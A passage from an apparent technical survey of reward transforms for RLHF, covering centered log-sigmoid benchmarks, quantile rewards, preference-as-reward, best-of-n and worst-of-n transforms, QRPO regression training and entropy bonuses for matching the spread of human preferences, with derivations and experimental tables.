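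The benchmark reward determines where the curve bends. The next table shows the optimal policies at β = 1 for three outputs with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Benchmark reward r₀ | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.592 | 0.305 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.381 | 0.335 |
| Raw reward | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |

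The policy hardly leaves the reference if the benchmark is low, because every output already counts as good, while a high benchmark makes the transform nearly linear over the rewards that occur, so the policy ends up close to the optimum for the raw reward. Wang and colleagues recommend a benchmark that is good, within the model's reach and in the range where the reward model is reliable. By default, they use the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards for the prompt. To estimate it, they scored 64 reference outputs per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation, treating the rewards as Gaussian. For harmlessness, they used canned refusals as benchmarks instead.

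The transform also requires the reward to be in the correct units. If a reward model doubles every reward gap, doubling β recovers the optimum for the untransformed reward, but σ(2(r − r₀)) is no longer a preference rate, and changing β cannot correct that.

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a reward model with 220 million parameters to train a small PaLM 2 model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the KL weight, ran PPO for 20,000 steps per run and judged the results with two models not used in training. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate under both judges at every KL divergence. When runs with about the same KL were compared, the one with the transformed reward produced fewer outputs with very low or very high rewards. Its outputs also used lists and told users to consult a professional less often, both of which the reward model overrated.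 One of the judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so the two may share some errors.

In the ablations, centering alone made no difference, as expected, since it only changes the offset. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw reward. Without centering, the unknown offset b(x) determines where each prompt falls on the curve, so training saturates too early on some prompts and the curve has no effect on others.

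Fu and colleagues tested the centered log-sigmoid, again with an 85th-percentile benchmark, and found that the win rate still fell during training. The final model won 48 percent of length-corrected comparisons with its starting point. That was far more than the 0.1 percent won by the model trained on the raw reward, but no improvement on the starting model. The researchers did not match the runs on KL. The value of β may also matter, because at a distance d above the benchmark, the transform leaves a possible further gain of about exp(−d), which is negligible only when it is small compared with β. At β = 0.01, d must exceed roughly 4.6, so a weak penalty lets the policy move well into the region that the transform was meant to flatten.

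The probabilistic reading also gives a rule for combining rewards. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently for a given output, the probability that it is good on both is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of centered log-sigmoids. Wang and colleagues compare an output that beats both benchmarks 90 percent of the time with one that beats one benchmark 45 percent of the time and the other 99 percent. The two outputs have the same total raw reward, but after the transform, the balanced output gets a relative boost of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

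This also changes best-of-n, because the transform applies to each reward before they are added. In experiments with up to 191 draws, the sum of transformed rewards produced more outputs above the reference median on both qualities than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. It also did better in PPO training, with the largest advantage at high KL. The benchmarks now act as weights, since a reward with a low benchmark saturates sooner, after which changes in the sum come mainly from the other reward.

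### A high win rate against the reference

Developers often report how frequently a trained model's output beats one from the starting model. To maximize this win rate, the engineer can write it as an average reward:

1. Draw y from π and z from π_ref for the same prompt. Count 1 if r(y) > r(z), one half for a tie and 0 otherwise.
2. For a fixed y, the average count is the share of reference outputs that y beats, with ties counted as half.
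3. The win rate is the average of that share under π.

Without ties, the share is the quantile reward u(y), so the policy with the highest win rate for its KL is the tilted policy for u. IPO produces the same reward when annotators never err and the comparison outputs come from the reference policy.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that any strictly increasing transform m of r leaves the quantile reward unchanged, because m(r(y)) > m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) > r(z). The transform may differ between prompts, so unknown per-prompt offsets in r don't change the quantile reward, and error-free comparisons give the method all the information it needs about r.

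However, the quantile transform discards real differences in reward spacing. If one prompt has outputs with rewards 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another has outputs with rewards 0, 10 and 20, both get the same quantile rewards and the same optimal policy when their reference probabilities match. This loss is most serious for rare disasters. Suppose the reference policy returns a dangerous output once in 1,000 times, with a reward of −100, while all its other outputs have rewards spread continuously between 0 and 1. At β = 1, optimizing the quantile reward lowers the dangerous output's probability only to about 0.0006, the same as if its reward were −0.01. Optimizing the raw reward would lower the probability to below 10⁻⁴⁵.

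Fu and colleagues propose preference as reward (PAR), the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over reference outputs z, which keeps some of the spacing between rewards. PAR is the win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for human judges, who sometimes choose the output with the lower reward. On the prompt with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the PAR values of neighboring outputs differ by only about 0.0025. On the prompt with rewards of 0, 10 and 20, PAR almost equals the quantile reward with ties counted as half. PAR therefore fits the goal of winning human comparisons more closely than the quantile reward does, but only PAR requires rewards in log-odds units.

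In the Gemma2-2B experiment, PAR had the highest length-corrected win rate of the rewards tested, at 71 percent. Its lead over dividing by the range was only 4 points, and those runs did not have matched KL. Part of PAR's benefit may come from easier training. PPO relies on a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder. In further tests with four base models, PAR helped clearly under PPO and another algorithm with a critic, but less under GRPO, which has no critic.

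Balashankar and colleagues tested the quantile reward with PaLM 2 models on two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarizing Reddit posts. They compared win rates across a range of KL divergences, using a larger model as the judge. The quantile reward did better on the dialogue tasks than IPO and two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n, and about as well on summarization. The judge agreed with human labels about 77 percent of the time.

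The quantile estimates used K = 100 reference outputs per prompt. Their standard error is √(u(1 − u)/K), or 0.022 at the 95th percentile. An error of that size changes an output's optimal odds by a factor of 1.24 at β = 0.1 and almost 9 at β = 0.01. In addition, every output that beats all 100 samples gets the same score of 1. At β = 0.01, the exact optimum puts about 63 percent of its probability above the 99th percentile, where 100 samples can hardly distinguish one output from another.

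### Win rates after best-of-n or worst-of-n

A developer may plan to draw several outputs from the trained model and keep the best. An attacker may do the opposite and repeat a harmful request until one answer gets through, so a developer concerned about safety may care about the worst of several outputs. Balashankar and colleagues derive rewards for both cases. For best-of-N, in which the trained policy and the reference each get N draws, the argument runs as follows:

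1. Let F(u) be the share of the policy's outputs with a quantile reward of at most u. The best of N draws is at most u with probability F(u)^N for the policy and u^N for the reference.
2. The policy's win rate is therefore 1 − N·∫ F(u)^N·u^(N−1) du, with the integral from 0 to 1.
3. Putting a little extra probability at quantile v raises F(u) for every u from v upward. The win rate changes in proportion to Φ(v) = −N²·∫ F(u)^(N−1)·u^(N−1) du, with the integral from v to 1.
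4. Φ is the reward to optimize. It depends on F, which depends on the optimal policy, so the computation alternates between the two until they agree.

The slope of Φ is N²·F(v)^(N−1)·v^(N−1). With N = 4, it rises from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 16 at the top, so Φ, like the max@k transform, rewards a chance of an excellent output more than steady quality. For worst-of-N, the slope uses 1 − F and 1 − v instead of F and v, so it is steepest at the bottom. The worst-of-N win rate is a convex function of the policy, so when β is small, a policy that satisfies the equations may not be optimal.

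Quantile rewards are uniformly distributed under the reference policy for every prompt and model, so a single calculation on an idealized model gives the curve of win rate against KL for all of them. An engineer can therefore choose a transform before training. Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u) comes close to the exact solution for best-of-4, and −exp(−10u) comes close for worst-of-4. At u = 1, exp(10u) has a slope of about 220,000, compared with 1 for u itself, so comparing exp(10u) with u at equal β would be meaningless.

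In training, exp(10u) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and up to 8 percent on summarization, relative to the best existing method. For worst-of-4 on harmlessness, −exp(−10u) gained up to 5 percent. The transform did not have to match N exactly. On helpfulness, exp(5u) and exp(10u) both beat the other methods when the evaluation used 2, 4 or 32 draws. Using a best-of-N reward is risky for a model that will answer only once, because the reward penalizes bad outputs lightly on the assumption that they will be filtered out.

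### Quantile rewards in regression training

The quantile reward also solves a computational problem. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives a target for each output:

β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β·log Z(x).

A network could learn this by ordinary regression, from one output at a time and from old data, if Z were known. For raw rewards with a long upper tail, Z is close to impossible to estimate. For quantile rewards without ties, it requires no estimation, because u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference:

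Z = ∫ exp(u/β) du = β·(exp(1/β) − 1), with the integral from 0 to 1.

The value is the same for every prompt. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues build a training method on this formula. They sample and score reference outputs for each prompt, estimate the quantile reward of each training output from those scores, and minimize the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A transform f of the quantile changes only the integral, which becomes ∫ exp(f(u)/β) du. For f(u) = log u, the integral equals β/(β + 1).

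Outputs gain probability only when their transformed reward exceeds β·log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. The method therefore lowers the probability of most training outputs when they come from the reference. Matrenok and colleagues warn that with a small β, the model has to generalize to better outputs it has not seen. Their small-β runs improved quickly at first and then degraded sharply, and they consider this regime unsuitable for training on many tasks at once.

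The table compares QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs: DPO, SimPO and REBEL. Each method was used to train 225 models. SimPO replaces the log-ratio in DPO with a length-normalized log-probability, and REBEL fits differences in raw reward. The first four rows give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the average percentage of tests passed on programming problems.

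| Starting model and data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 |

QRPO ranks first or ties for first in every row. The comparison with REBEL comes closest to comparing quantile and raw rewards, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in whether they use pairs. The quantile estimates were also often crude. The Magpie-Air runs used one reference score per prompt, so the estimated quantile could only be 0 or 1, and the UltraFeedback runs used three. The results support the regression method more than they support the quantile as the right shape for the reward.

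The transform's exact shape should matter little at the small values of β in the chat runs (0.0003 to 0.003), because the optimal policies for different smooth transforms of the quantile converge as β goes to zero, apart from a rescaling of β. The theorem by Matrenok and colleagues requires the transform to have a finite value and a nonzero slope s at the top of the scale. The shortfall 1 − u then approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean β/s.

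The rewards u and log u both have a slope of 1 at u = 1, and best-of-n optimizes log u. At β = 0.1, the optimum for u has a win rate of 0.900 and a KL divergence of 1.30, compared with 0.917 and 1.49 for log u. At β = 0.01, both win rates are 0.990 and the divergences are 3.61 and 3.63. The difference at β = 0.1 is almost entirely due to regularization strength, since log u reaches a win rate of 0.8995 when β is retuned to give a divergence of 1.30. Transforms with nearly the same optimum can still perform differently in actual training. In preliminary runs, log u did slightly worse than u.

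The derivation fails when rewards tie, and the convention for handling ties can change the objective. Suppose a checker marks outputs as correct or incorrect, and the reference is correct with probability p. If the quantile reward is the share of reference outputs that an output matches or beats, as in QRPO, a wrong output scores 1 − p and a correct one scores 1, a gap of p. At β = 0.1, training should multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 3,000 on a prompt with p = 0.8 but by only 1.1 on one with p = 0.01. If ties count as half, the gap is 0.5 on every prompt and the factor is always 148. Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula for Z when there are only a few reward levels.

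Partial credit for programs can cause the same problem, since many programs may fail every test. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok and colleagues used quantile rewards for their 2026 max@k experiments on code and acknowledged that the method is only approximate when rewards tie. They did not run the raw-reward version, so the experiments show the effect of changing k but not how quantile rewards compare with raw ones.

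### The spread of human preferences

For questions of taste or opinion, a developer may want the model's answers to vary as people's preferences do. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 70 percent of the time when it gives one of the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target is

π_T(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask which penalty makes this policy optimal. They let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for an unknown function R and solve for it:

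1. At the optimum, moving probability between outputs must not help, so r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) has the same value for every y.
2. Under the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.
3. The left-hand side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ average to constants, so only −log π matters, and its average is the entropy. The objective is reward plus an entropy bonus with weight 1.

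The usual KL penalty misses this target because the resulting policy multiplies human preferences by the reference policy's probabilities. If 70 percent of people prefer an answer and the reference gives it 80 percent of the time, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives it about 90 percent of the time. The tilted policy will almost never give an answer that the reference almost never gives. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing KL with another divergence of the same family does not remove the bias. In general, no monotone transform of r removes it either, because the reward that hits the target under a KL penalty with β = 1 is r − log π_ref, which also depends on how likely the reference is to produce each output.

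This goal requires more cardinal information than maximizing average reward at a given KL. The reward gaps must equal the log-odds of human preferences, and no free parameter remains to correct an error in their scale. Doubling the gaps turns a 70 percent preference into 84 percent, and dividing them by β = 0.1 turns it into 99.98 percent. A ranking is not enough because it shows only which answer the majority prefers.

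Without the reference, the policy also gives some probability to gibberish. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. For OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was about 2,300 with the entropy bonus and 7 with the KL penalty. To remedy this, they apply the entropy bonus only to outputs whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They prove that such a policy still matches preferences among the outputs above the threshold.

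They then sampled pairs of outputs and compared each model's relative probabilities with the preference rates that the reward model predicted. Compared with the usual KL penalty, the average divergence between the two fell 29 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The divergence measures only agreement with the reward model, so it would not show whether the reward model misjudges how people disagree.

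Matching preferences between texts also differs from matching preferences between opinions. Suppose people are evenly divided between tea and coffee, and there are ten equally good ways to recommend tea but only one to recommend coffee. The target policy gives all eleven texts the same probability, so it recommends tea 91 percent of the time. An engineer who cares about the balance of opinions has to group the texts by opinion first.

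### Rewards and information for each goal

In the table, u is the quantile reward, r₀ is the benchmark reward and z is an output drawn from the reference policy.

| Goal | Reward to optimize | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward at a given KL | r | Relative reward gaps |
| Outputs that people judge good | log σ(r − r₀) | Gaps in log-odds units and a benchmark for each prompt |
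| Wins by the reward model's ranking | u | A ranking and reference samples |
| Wins in human comparisons | Average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) | Gaps in log-odds units and reference samples |
| Wins after best-of-n or worst-of-n | Φ(u), or approximately exp(tu) or −exp(−tu) with t > 0 | A ranking, reference samples and n |
| The spread of human preferences | r − log π_ref, with β = 1 | Gaps in log-odds units, reference probabilities and a rule for excluding gibberish |
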